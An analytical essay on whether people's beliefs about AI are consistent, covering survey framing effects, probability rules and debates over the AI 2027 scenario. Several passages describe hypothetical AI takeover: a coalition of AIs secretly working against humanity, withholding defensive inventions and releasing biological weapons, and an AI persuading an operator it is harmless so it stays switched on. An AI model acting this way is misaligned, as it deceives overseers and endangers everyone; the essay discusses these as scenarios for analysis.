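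These scales prescribe what the words should mean, so they are weak evidence of what a speaker who has never seen one means by them. Some people call an outcome likely when it is only the most probable of several. A person who gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving in the 2030s, 35% in the 2040s and 25% later or never might say that it will "likely" arrive in the 2030s. She might also say that it will "likely" not arrive before 2040, because she gives that a 60% chance. An interviewer who asks her for numbers will find that her credences are coherent and that she used "likely" carelessly.

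### Ten pairs of claims

The pairs below include things that sceptics, optimists and worried people say. Most of them conflict only if the speaker accepts a further premise.

| First claim | Second claim | Grade | Bridging premise, or reason there is no conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will never match humans at every task | All jobs will be automatable by 2050 | Conflict given a premise | Every task is part of some job |
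| Nobody can foresee AI's effects | AI certainly won't be catastrophic | Conflict given a premise | People should be certain only of what someone can foresee |
| AI is only a text predictor | Whoever leads in AI will dominate the world | Conflict given a premise | A text predictor can't give anyone that much power |
| We can always switch it off | It could outwit any human opponent | Conflict given a premise | It would try to stay on, and outwitting people would be enough |
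| Today's AI is overhyped | Advanced AI is a grave danger | Apparent conflict | The claims are about different systems |
| AGI will arrive by 2030 | Economic growth will be ordinary in 2050 | Conflict given a premise | AGI would transform growth within 20 years |
| Nobody will ever control a superintelligent AI | Our country will build one and control it | Strict contradiction | None needed |
| If anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies | Extinction from AI isn't inevitable | Apparent conflict | Perhaps nobody will build it |
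| AI will soon make goods and services abundant | People will still need savings in old age | Conflict given a premise | Everyone will share in the abundance |
| AI will cure ageing by 2029 | People will be helpless against an AI's biological weapons in 2030 | Conflict given a premise | People could use equally advanced technology to defend themselves |

The claims in the first pair can both be true, although they sound contradictory, because some tasks, such as being a good friend, belong to no job. The reversed claims are harder to reconcile. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see what occupation they couldn't do, since Grace and colleagues note that an occupation might naturally be understood as a complex task or a set of tasks.

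The claim that nobody can foresee AI's effects is often a step in the safe uncertainty fallacy, which concludes from this uncertainty that things will be fine. A speaker who makes this claim and also says that AI will "certainly" go well contradicts herself if nobody can be certain of an outcome that nobody can foresee, and almost everyone accepts that premise. She could reject it by saying that she has faith that things will go well, but she could then no longer present her certainty as a forecast.

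Vladimir Putin told Russian students in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Someone can agree with him and still call a chatbot a text predictor, since companies train the underlying model to predict text. Calling it "only a text predictor" adds a claim about what the system can do, and that claim could conflict with Putin's. Even then, the person may be consistent, because they may be thinking of chatbots in one statement and autonomous weapons in the other.

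The claim about switching AI off can be true without the switch offering much protection. An operator may be able to cut the power at any time but not want to, because the system has persuaded her that it is harmless. Someone who believes both claims in that pair might also think that the AI would not object to being off. If so, that person's confidence depends on what the AI wants, and the switch adds little to it.

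Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for criticising inflated claims about current AI, also signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. These positions do not conflict, because a system can be less capable than advertised and still do harm, and later systems may be far more capable.

The pair about economic growth shows how to test a bridging premise that a person only partly accepts. Suppose she thinks AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030, and that if it does, there is an 80% chance that growth in 2050 won't be ordinary. Multiplying these gives 48%, so ordinary growth in 2050 can have at most a 52% chance. If she gives ordinary growth a 70% chance, she has contradicted herself. To keep both the 60% and the 70%, she would have to cut the 80% to 50% or less, perhaps because she expects laws or energy shortages to limit AGI's effect on growth.

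Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* reports that Soares puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 50%, but also that he said in an October 2026 interview, "I don't think it's inevitable". These statements are consistent, since the book's title is a claim about what will happen if someone builds superintelligence, and Soares wants governments to prevent that. If he believes the title almost literally, his estimate is mainly a forecast that someone will build it.

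Titles can mislead in other ways. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) regrets not calling his scenario "AI 2028", as a colleague had urged, because its authors expected slightly slower progress than it describes.

### Vitalik Buterin's criticism of AI 2027

The last pair in the table comes from the essay Kokotajlo was answering. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, published it in July 2025. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a single AI system, Consensus-1, gains control of the world. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly through major cities, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few survivors.

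Buterin objects that in this story the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves barely changes. He calls this "incompatible with the scenario's own admission" that even in the bad ending, cures for cancer and ageing and the uploading of human minds will be available by 2029. In his view, a world with such medicine should also be able to protect itself from a virus. He estimates that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of four, instant warnings to infected people by three, and stronger immune systems by one and a half. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18, which he thinks is enough to stop even measles.

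He applies the same reasoning to other technology. If the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters. He adds that these defences would fail if Consensus-1 controlled all local security forces, could hack everyone's defences at once, or controlled what people read and hear so completely that nobody prepared.

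Kokotajlo replied, "I don't see the contradiction". He imagines that during 2028 the leading AI companies absorb, partner with or crush their competitors. New technologies then come almost entirely from AIs that belong to, or descend from, one American and one Chinese company, and these AIs are secretly working against humanity. Abram Demski, another commenter, added that AIs in such a coalition could fail to develop a defence that threatened their plans, or produce a poor version of it.

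The charge depends on a bridging premise, that people outside the AI coalition would have the advanced technology and be free to use it. Kokotajlo rejects this premise, so the scenario doesn't strictly contradict itself. A strict contradiction would have been much more damaging, because it would have left the scenario with no chance of happening. A scenario is a long list of events that all have to happen, so its authors can think it very improbable and still publish it as an illustration.

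Kokotajlo admits that, as far as he remembers, *AI 2027* doesn't say what happens to the competitors in this ending, so Buterin had found a real gap. Kokotajlo's reply fills it, but commits him to an extreme concentration of power within about two years. Tom Davidson doubted that AIs could hold back defensive inventions without arousing suspicion, since the company's staff could ask human experts for ideas and notice what the AIs had left out. Kokotajlo answered that the staff would never agree on whether an omission was sinister, but conceded that the situation would be different if everyone at the company distrusted the AIs and wanted such defences.

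Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagreed about how large a lead matters. Kokotajlo thinks well-meaning AIs that are six months behind would probably lose. Davidson thinks a six-month delay would be acceptable, because building physical defences and taking over the world would both take years. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin described how a lead can widen. If two companies' AIs double in capability every three months and one company is six months behind, its rival's AI is always four times as capable. If the doubling time falls to a month and a half, the same six-month lead makes the rival's AI sixteen times as capable. This supports Kokotajlo's view, but only if progress accelerates like that.

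Kokotajlo accepted several of Buterin's other points. He expects real events to be messier than the scenario, which he and his co-authors kept simple partly to save words. He also agrees that slower progress would leave more room for defence. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about facts, such as whether any company close to the leader would have an AI that people could trust.

### When conduct conflicts with belief

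No action contradicts a belief by itself. Edgington imagines two people who believe there will be no storm at sea. One takes his boat out because he is virtually certain of it, while the other stays ashore because he thinks it only slightly more likely than not. Even people who are equally confident may act differently if one of them wants the trip more or can travel by train. A critic who accuses someone of not living by their beliefs therefore needs premises about what that person wants and what else they could do.

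A conflict can sometimes be found without knowing a person's aims. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, asked language models for the probability that a patient had a disease and, separately, for a decision about the diagnosis. One of their tests is whether the choice between two options moves in a single direction as the stated probability rises. If nothing else had changed, a person who stocks a bunker when her P(doom) is 5%, empties it at 10% and stocks it again at 20% would fail this test, whatever her aims. The method needs many comparable choices, so it is of little use for someone who decides once whether to work for an AI company.

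People may do badly on tests of whether their stated beliefs stay the same when the decision that depends on them changes. Yamin and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which more than half of the participants failed such a test.

Judgements about what is worth doing also need bridging premises. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked researchers about one version of the alignment problem, in which an advanced AI may give people "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of those asked, 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today.

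These answers conflict only if an important and difficult problem is always a good one to work on now. Suppose solving one problem would be worth 100 units and a year's work has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving it, while solving another would be worth 20 units and a year's work has a 1 in 100 chance. The expected value of a year's work is 0.1 units on the first problem and 0.2 on the second. A researcher might also think alignment will be easier to study once more advanced systems exist. Her answers would be harder to reconcile if she believed that the problem must be solved before AGI arrives, that AGI is close, and that more work today would make a real difference.

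### Warning of catastrophe while building AI

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance that AI will go very badly at 25%. All three companies have continued to build more powerful systems. This looks inconsistent, since few engineers would keep working on a bridge they thought had a 25% chance of collapsing.

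An AI company leader's work conflicts with her warnings only if she wants to avoid catastrophe more than she wants anything the work brings, and believes that stopping would make catastrophe less likely. People who defend such work usually deny the second condition, arguing that if a careful company stopped, less careful ones would carry on. Suppose she puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% if her company continues and 28% if it stops. Continuing then serves her aim of avoiding catastrophe. If her estimates are instead 25% and 20%, she is accepting five extra percentage points of risk for the sake of something else, and she should be able to say what it is.

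To use this defence, she must believe that her company does more to make AI safe than to speed up the race. Also, only one company can be the most careful. If three leaders each believe this about their own company, at least two are wrong, although none has contradicted herself.

Buterin argues against well-meaning people joining a leading laboratory to help it win. He thinks a single dominant AI would be dangerous even if its makers meant well, because nobody else could resist it if it turned out to have harmful goals. If he is right, someone who joins for that reason has misjudged the effect of her work. That would be a factual error, and her conduct could still be consistent with her beliefs.

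Soares wants governments to halt all training of general-purpose AI. The argument that careless rivals would keep building it does not work against this proposal, because a halt would bind the rivals too. If a leader says she builds AI only because others would do so anyway, but opposes a rule that would stop everyone, she needs another reason for opposing it, such as a belief that nobody could enforce the rule.

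Another defence is that the benefits of advanced AI justify some risk. Suppose a person values extinction at 0 and a future without advanced AI at 1. If she values a future with safe advanced AI at 1.5, she should accept up to a 33% chance of extinction to get it. If she values it at 1.05, she should accept less than 5%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which weighs the risk of extinction against faster growth in consumption, finds that its results are extremely sensitive to humanity's aversion to risk. Even under more conservative assumptions, it concludes that society spends far too little on making AI safe. So a leader could consistently accept the gamble, but she would find it harder to justify neglecting safety research.

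Most of the people who would bear this risk never agreed to it. That is a serious moral objection to building such systems, but it doesn't show that the leader's actions conflict with her own beliefs and aims.

### Expecting AGI and saving for retirement

Soares has not paid into his retirement account for a decade. Elon Musk also thinks saving for the distant future is pointless, but because he expects AI to create abundance, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk, Worth $868.5b, Claims Saving Money Is 'Pointless' in AI Future* reports. The fact that someone has stopped saving therefore doesn't show which of these futures she expects.

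Many people who expect AGI soon continue to save. One contributor to the forum discussion *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you* was "still saving for retirement" but spending more freely on other things. This is a reasonable compromise for someone who is unsure, and even forecasters who expect AGI early are unsure. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* states that nobody associated with the scenario puts the chance of AI transforming the world within twenty years above 95%.

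Suppose a 40-year-old thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI will arrive before she retires. If it arrives, she thinks there is a 25% chance that everyone will be dead, a 45% chance that everyone will be too rich to need savings, and a 30% chance that savings will still matter. The chance that her savings will matter is therefore 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30, or 44%. If a dollar saved today would be worth two dollars when she retires, its average value to her is 88 cents. She may still prefer to save it, because an extra dollar could matter far more if she is old and poor than it does now.

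The case for saving is stronger if AGI would make investments rise sharply. If a dollar she saves would be worth ten dollars in the 24% of futures where AGI has arrived and savings still matter, and two dollars in the 20% without AGI, its average value is $2.80. In the discussion *How much money should we be saving for retirement*, one contributor made this argument for buying shares in AI companies, and another suggested that savings are more valuable to people who expect AI to take their jobs soon. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* takes the case for saving further.

 

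This 2025 paper models an economy in which a person's share of future AI labour depends on her wealth. People who expect transformative AI therefore compete to save before it arrives, although nobody's share changes if everyone does the same. The model predicts extremely high savings rates, which, according to the paper, probably overstate how much people would really save.

Optimism about AI doesn't rule out saving either. *AI may be useful, but you still need to save for retirement*, written by a self-described AI optimist in The Straits Times, argues that if AI cured cancer, people would live longer and need money for more years. Human carers might also become more expensive. Musk could reply that robots will provide the care, so he and the writer disagree about whether the abundance AI creates would cover what old people need.

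Saving sometimes conflicts with a person's beliefs. A person might be certain that money will be worthless within five years, yet go without things she wants now to build up a pension. If she cares only about her own comfort and gets nothing else from saving, she is acting against her beliefs. She could resolve the contradiction by spending the money or by admitting that she isn't certain.

Critics sometimes challenge people who expect AGI soon to bet on it, and take refusal as a sign that they don't mean what they say. A commenter on a forum post about *AI 2027* offered to bet up to $10,000 against early AGI, but acknowledged that the offer wouldn't suit anyone who is certain that doom or utopia will soon follow. Such a person could win the bet and have no use for the money. Someone who thinks ordinary life might continue for years after AGI can't give this reason, but may have others, such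 as needing the money now or doubting that the two sides would agree on what counts as AGI.

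## Conflicting answers caused by question wording and random error

Surveys of AI researchers contain pairs of figures that one person could not consistently believe. Such a pair is evidence of contradictory beliefs only if the same people gave both figures. Even then, a small change in question wording or a random error may have caused the difference.

### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The survey by Grace and colleagues, the source of the earlier finding about optimists who give weight to disaster, took place in October 2023. They emailed 18,459 working addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, offered each person $50, and received 2,778 responses. They put most questions to only some respondents to keep the survey short, and they often gave randomly chosen groups different versions of a question. Random groups of this size should hold much the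 same views on average, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording is responsible. The difference is called a framing effect when both versions ask about the same thing.

One group of 1,714 estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Their combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. Another group of 774 estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast reached 50% only in 2116. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption. The 69-year gap is surprising because machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. The gap also exceeded 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

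Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason for the gap. If the two questions describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect, but the questions differed in other ways. Only the task question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so people answering the occupation question may have allowed for wars or economic collapse. The occupation question also came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and about which occupation would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about jobs that are hard to automate may have led people to give later dates. In the 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues add that respondents may have pictured physical work when they thought of occupations but not when they thought of tasks, or may have answered about adoption despite the instruction. In the October 2025 journal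 version, they replace these two suggestions with the possibility that people see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions imply.

A third estimate from the same survey is much closer to the answer for tasks than to the one for occupations. Respondents said how far their own area of AI had moved towards human-level performance since they began working in it. Extending that rate of progress gives a median of 19 more years, compared with 24 years for all tasks and 93 for all occupations. This doesn't show that the task answer is right, since a single area may be easier than all tasks together.

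Answers also depended on whether the question asked for years or probabilities. Half the respondents named the years by which they would give a milestone a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within set periods (10, 20 and 40 years for the task question). Those who named years put the 50% point for all tasks 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. Both halves had the same definition and instructions, so this is a clearer framing effect than the gap between tasks and occupations. It also appeared in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they weight them equally.

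The figures 17 and 34 each come from fitting a smooth curve to every person's three answers and then averaging the curves, so neither is a figure that respondents agreed on. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement calls. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing effects among the limitations of expert surveys, and notes that such surveys may over-represent optimists about the field.

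The survey also had three questions about extinction.

| What would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

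The second event is narrower than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. By the consequence rule, it can't be more probable, yet its median is twice as high. The same was true in 2022.

The gap between the medians overstates how much the two groups' answers differ. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers like 5% and 10%. Slightly fewer than half of the first group gave 10% or more, compared with slightly more than half of the second, which is enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. The means are only 3.2 points apart. But given the spread of the answers, random groups of this size would differ that much less than 1% of the time if the wording had no effect. Grace and colleagues describe the answers as mostly consistent and offer no specific explanation for the higher one. Perhaps naming a cause makes a catastrophe easier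 to imagine.

The successor survey, which researchers answered in December 2024, shows one of these gaps again. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the 50% date was 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations. The gap has narrowed to 56 years, and the authors still consider its cause unclear. The median for extinction from AI advances in general rose from 5% to 10%, the same as the 2023 median for loss of control. If the loss-of-control median has not changed, the two are now equal. The mean of 18% given earlier combines the answers to all three extinction questions, so it can't show whether respondents still gave the narrower event a higher probability.

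### Who gave which answer

No respondent to the 2023 survey saw more than one of the three extinction questions, so nobody gave both 5% to extinction from AI advances and 10% to extinction from losing control of AI. Random assignment should have made the groups similar, so some people asked about losing control would probably have given a lower figure if they had been asked about AI advances instead. But someone who saw both questions together might have noticed the conflict and given consistent answers. The gap shows that wording affects the figures people give, but not that any one respondent was incoherent.

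The same is true of the gap between 17 and 34 years. According to the paper's methods section, each person was randomly assigned one form of answer and used it throughout.

The methods section is less explicit about tasks and occupations. Most questions went to random subsets of respondents, and the two counts, 1,714 and 774, add up to fewer than 2,778, so they could be separate groups. A results summary by AI Impacts, quoted in the forum post *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, states that some participants were asked about tasks and others about occupations, so this gap, too, is between different people.

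Commentators have sometimes missed this. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi asked whether the researchers really expect AI that does everything better than people to go largely unused for generations. Anyone who gave both dates would have to answer that question, but a researcher who gave only 2047 might well have said, if asked, that all occupations would be automatable by 2048.

The design does allow one comparison within the same people. Every respondent was supposed to say how likely "extremely bad" long-run effects would be, assuming machines can do every task, and also answered one of the three extinction questions. About 38% put the chance of extremely bad effects at 10% or more, but 47% of those asked about extinction or disempowerment from AI advances put the chance of that outcome at 10% or more. If the group asked that question was typical of all respondents, at least 9%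 of the group must have put extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more and extremely bad effects below 10%. These answers conflict only given further premises, for example that permanent disempowerment would be extremely bad and that AI that cannot yet do every task is unlikely to cause it.

Grace and colleagues found that 196 respondents, or 7% of the total, contradicted themselves by giving a milestone a lower probability of being reached by a later date than by an earlier one. They treated these answers as errors and removed them. Some may have been typing mistakes or misreadings of the form, in which case the contradictory answers did not reflect what the respondents believed.

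### Coherent people with incoherent medians

A group's median answers can break the rules of probability even when the same people answer every question and each person's answers are coherent. Suppose three people each divide 100% among three dates for AGI.

| | AGI by 2035 | AGI from 2036 to 2060 | Later or never | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 80% | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Second person | 10% | 80% | 10% | 100% |
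| Third person | 10% | 10% | 80% | 100% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Mean | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 100% |

One of the three outcomes must happen, but the medians add up to only 30% because each median is unaffected by the one person who thinks that outcome likely. The medians don't describe a "typical forecaster", since no forecaster gave all three of these probabilities and anyone who did would be badly incoherent.

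On the 2023 survey's question about long-run effects, the median answers among respondents working in academia were 10% for extremely good effects, 25% for good, 20% for neutral, 15% for bad and 5% for extremely bad. These medians add up to 75%, although each person's answers had to add up to 100%.

Means don't have this problem, as long as the same people answer all the questions and none of the probabilities is conditional. But means can be coherent even when each person's answers are not. If one person gives 70% to AGI by 2040 and 50% to no AGI by then, and another gives 30% and 50%, both sets of answers are incoherent, but their means are a coherent 50% and 50%.

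The median extinction answers of 5% and 10% come from two groups that saw different wording. Taking medians doesn't explain why the narrower event got the higher figure. If everyone in a group gives the narrower event a probability no higher than the broader one, the group's median for the narrower event can't be higher either. So one group of coherent people answering both questions couldn't have produced these medians.

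### When believers in contradictory theories are missing

Research on conspiracy theories has had a similar problem. In *Dead and Alive* (2012), Wood, Douglas and Sutton reported that the more strongly people agreed that Princess Diana faked her own death, the more strongly they agreed that she was murdered. A second study found the same pattern for the claims that Osama bin Laden was already dead when American forces raided his compound and that he was still alive. The researchers suggested that people who distrust the authorities find any cover-up theory appealing, even theories that contradict each other. Other writers took the finding to mean that many people believe contradictory theories at the same time.

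*Just Dead, Not Alive* (van Prooijen et al., 2023) traced the correlation to people who reject both theories. There are usually many such people, and their matching answers make the two sets of answers correlate.

For example, a hundred people might rate two claims about AI companies from 1 (strong disagreement) to 7 (strong agreement), with 4 as the midpoint. One claim is that the companies have already built AGI in secret, and the other is that they secretly know AGI is impossible.

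| Number of people | AGI already exists in secret | Companies know AGI is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 3 | 5 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.76, which is very high for a study of opinions, but nobody agrees with both claims. Among the twenty people who agree with either one, the correlation is perfectly negative, since everyone who accepts one claim rejects the other. A researcher has to count the people who agree with both claims, because a high correlation doesn't show that anyone does.

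A person can rate both claims as more likely than most people do without contradicting herself. If she gives the first a 20% chance and the second 10%, her beliefs are coherent because the two add up to less than 100%. Likewise, surveys that find a correlation between fearing that AI will take everyone's job and fearing that the AI industry will collapse don't necessarily show a contradiction.

### Small probabilities and the form of the answer

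Answers about very unlikely events are especially easy to shift. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI under different question formats. The estimates were lower by a factor of almost a million when the question included example odds of rare events.

Percentages make it awkward to express a very small chance. A person who thinks extinction from AI is extremely unlikely may write 1% because it is the smallest whole number above zero, without meaning that the chance is really one in a hundred. Example odds give her a way to write something smaller, but they may also suggest that the researcher expects a small number. The experiment shows that the format can largely determine the answer, but not which format is better.

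A person who put the probability of extinction at both 2% and 1 in 50 million would contradict herself. She might also have no settled estimate, only a feeling that extinction is very unlikely. Asking her whether she thinks extinction is more or less likely than some familiar risk would tell an interviewer more than asking which number she stands by.

Grace and colleagues think a similar effect might apply to AI researchers to some degree, although their quantitative training may protect them. They also note that 71% of people who had thought a lot or a great deal about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought about them little or very little. They conclude that people who have thought a lot about the subject are unlikely to give radically lower answers after seeing more examples of risks. But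 these people may have thought about it because they were already worried, so their higher figures aren't necessarily better.

### Adding a detail or listing the causes

The extinction answers resemble the conjunction fallacy, in which added detail makes a claim seem more likely. In *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 students which was more probable, that she was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second option can't be more probable, but 85% of the students picked it. Each student saw both options, so the error, if it was one, can be attributed to individual students.

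Critics reply that many of the students read the question differently. Next to "bank teller and active in the feminist movement", "bank teller" can suggest a bank teller who isn't active in it, which could well be less probable given Linda's history. Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule this out by rewriting the first option to say that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the movement, and 57% of another group still chose the detailed option. So the misreading seems to explain only some of the answers. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) argued that people also take "probable" to mean something like "plausible", and that far fewer make the mistake when asked how many of a hundred women like Linda fit each description.

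The first of these replies can't explain the extinction answers. Respondents who were asked about losing control of AI weren't shown the general question with it, so they had no reason to read the general event as excluding loss of control. Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern with separate groups of professional forecasters in 1982. Those asked about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in US-Soviet diplomatic relations gave higher probabilities than those asked only about the break.

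Listing the ways something could happen also tends to raise its estimated probability. *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) reports an experiment in which students estimated the chance that a randomly chosen American death had a natural cause. The average was 58%. For heart disease, cancer and other natural causes taken separately, the averages were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73% for the same set of deaths.

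Support theory explains this by supposing that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. A description's support is how strong the evidence for it seems to the person. The probability she gives it is its support divided by the total support for it and its alternative. If "an AI catastrophe this century" has a support of 1 and "no AI catastrophe this century" has 9, she will answer 10%. If she instead hears "a catastrophe this century from an AI-designed pathogen, a war started by AI, loss of control of AI, or any other AI-related cause", more possibilities come to mind, and the support might rise to 2. She will then answer 2/11, or about 18%, although the event hasn't changed.

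The theory implies that the probabilities a person gives to a claim and its negation still add up to 100%, since each is judged against the other. An interviewer who checks only the negation rule could therefore find nothing wrong with either 10% or 18%, because the conflict would appear only when the answers to the two descriptions are compared.

People may also read these questions differently. A student who hears "natural causes" may think mainly of old age, forget that the phrase covers cancer, and so answer about a narrower set of deaths than the researchers intended. A list can also remind a person of causes that she would have counted all along, in which case the higher figure reflects her views better. However, Sloman and colleagues (2004) found that listing atypical examples can lower the total, presumably because people concentrate on the unlikely cases listed and neglect the more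 likely ones.

People commonly give the specific forms of an event probabilities that add up to more than the probability they give the event overall. For example, a person might give 10% to an AI catastrophe overall, then 6% to loss of control, 5% to a pathogen and 4% to a war, which add up to 15%. She has contradicted herself if no two of these can happen together, but if they often would, 10% for at least one of them is coherent.

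### Random error in a person's answers

People also give different answers to the same question on different days. In *Surprisingly Rational*, Costello and Watts (2014) proposed that many well-known errors in probability judgement come from this kind of random variation. In their model, a person estimates how probable something is by recalling cases and counting those in which it happened. She misreads each case with probability d, which is less than one half.

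If the event happens in a proportion p of the cases, she counts the proportion p(1 − d) correctly and adds (1 − p)d by mistake. Her expected answer is therefore

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = (1 − 2d)p + d.

Errors in opposite directions cancel only when p is 50%. For a rare event, she can wrongly count many more cases than she can wrongly miss, so her average answer is too high. With d = 0.1, the formula gives these results.

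| Probability without noise | Average answer |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 2% | 11.6% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 98% | 88.4% |

If someone's recalled cases would support a 2% chance of catastrophe without noise, noise of this size raises her average answer to 11.6%, nearly six times as high. If they would support a 1% chance, her average answer is 10.8%. These averages are so close that her answers on different days could easily rank the 1% risk above the 2% risk.

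The model also produces totals above 100%. If a person's probabilities without noise are 60% for AGI by 2040, 30% for AGI between 2041 and 2080, and 10% for later or never, her average answers are 58%, 34% and 18%, which add up to 110%. Each further outcome adds d to the total. Listing three causes of natural death instead of one therefore adds 2d, so a d of 0.075 would account for the 15-point difference between the two totals. Noise and support theory can both explain that result.

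Costello and Watts tested whether people follow the rules of probability apart from the noise by combining answers so that the noise cancels. Under probability theory, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) must equal zero. The noise adds d to each of the four answers, but two are added and two subtracted, so the average of the whole expression is still zero.

Suppose that, without noise, a person's probabilities are 60% for AGI by 2040, 30% for a global AI treaty by 2040, 20% for both and 70% for at least one. With noise, their average answers are 58%, 34%, 26% and 66%, but 58 + 34 − 26 − 66 = 0, so the noise cancels. When Costello and Watts asked people about everyday events such as the weather, the average for this combination was close to zero, while combinations in which noise shouldn't cancel differed from zero in the direction the model predicts.

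If noise affects "A and B" and A equally, a person should rate the combination as more probable than A at most about half the time, but 85% of students did so in the Linda problem. Costello and Watts therefore allow somewhat more noise in their model for judgements about combinations. A rival theory, the Bayesian sampler of Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), predicts the same kind of average answers from a different cause. It supposes that people recall only a few cases, know that such a small sample is unreliable, and sensibly move their answers towards the middle. Nobody can recall past cases of extinction from AI, so a person who estimates its probability this way must be counting imagined futures.

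### Asking the same question again

Asking the same questions repeatedly can help separate random error from a lasting contradiction. The person who gave 60% to AGI by 2035 and 50% to AGI by 2040 might answer differently on another day. Suppose her answers to each question vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The difference between her two answers then has a standard deviation of about 14 points, so a single ten-point reversal could easily be random error. If she answered both questions on 16 occasions, the difference between her two averages would have a standard deviation of only about 3.5 points, and random variation alone would be very unlikely to produce an average reversal of ten points.

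Few people would sit through 16 rounds, but even two are useful. If she gives 60% and 50% in the first round and 52% and 61% in the second, the reversal in the first round was probably noise. If a reversal of about the same size appears in both rounds, it more likely reflects what she thinks, perhaps because she means something more demanding by AGI when the date is later.

An interviewer who repeats questions has to keep the respondent from answering from memory, which would make her views seem more settled than they are. Leaving a few weeks between rounds and mixing the questions with others would help. But she may also read important news in those weeks and change her mind, so a different answer would not necessarily be an error.

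Averaging a person's repeated answers removes the random variation but not the pull towards 50%. If the noise model is right, the person whose probabilities for three AGI dates added up to 110% will average 110% however often she answers, so this total alone doesn't prove settled incoherence. Better tests use rules in which the pull cancels, such as the negation rule or the equation for "and" and "or". Checking which of two averages is higher is also a fair test, because equal noise in both questions brings the averages closer together without reversing their order.

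### A question about the panel itself

Sometimes the conflict comes from how a person's answer was reported. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts who regularly make AI forecasts. One LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. It asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each description at that time as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, and FRI's summary presented this as the probability that experts gave to rapid progress.

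The probability a panellist gives to rapid progress is different from the share of the panel she expects to choose "rapid". Suppose she gives rapid progress a 5% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to recognise it if it happens, but she also expects 15% to choose "rapid" if it doesn't, because people disagree about what they see. Her forecast for the share of the panel should be 0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 15%, or about 19%. The two figures would have to match only if she expected the whole panel to judge correctly.

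If she said in an interview that rapid progress by 2030 had a 5% chance, a reader who relied on the summary would wrongly think she had told the panel 19% for the same event, which would be a strict contradiction. She had answered two different questions, and her answers were consistent.

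## Checking a forecaster's numbers, and whether consistency predicts accuracy

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, checked several hundred people's forecasts for inconsistencies, asked the experts among them to recheck doubtful answers, and removed some of the inconsistent answers that remained. They surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average.

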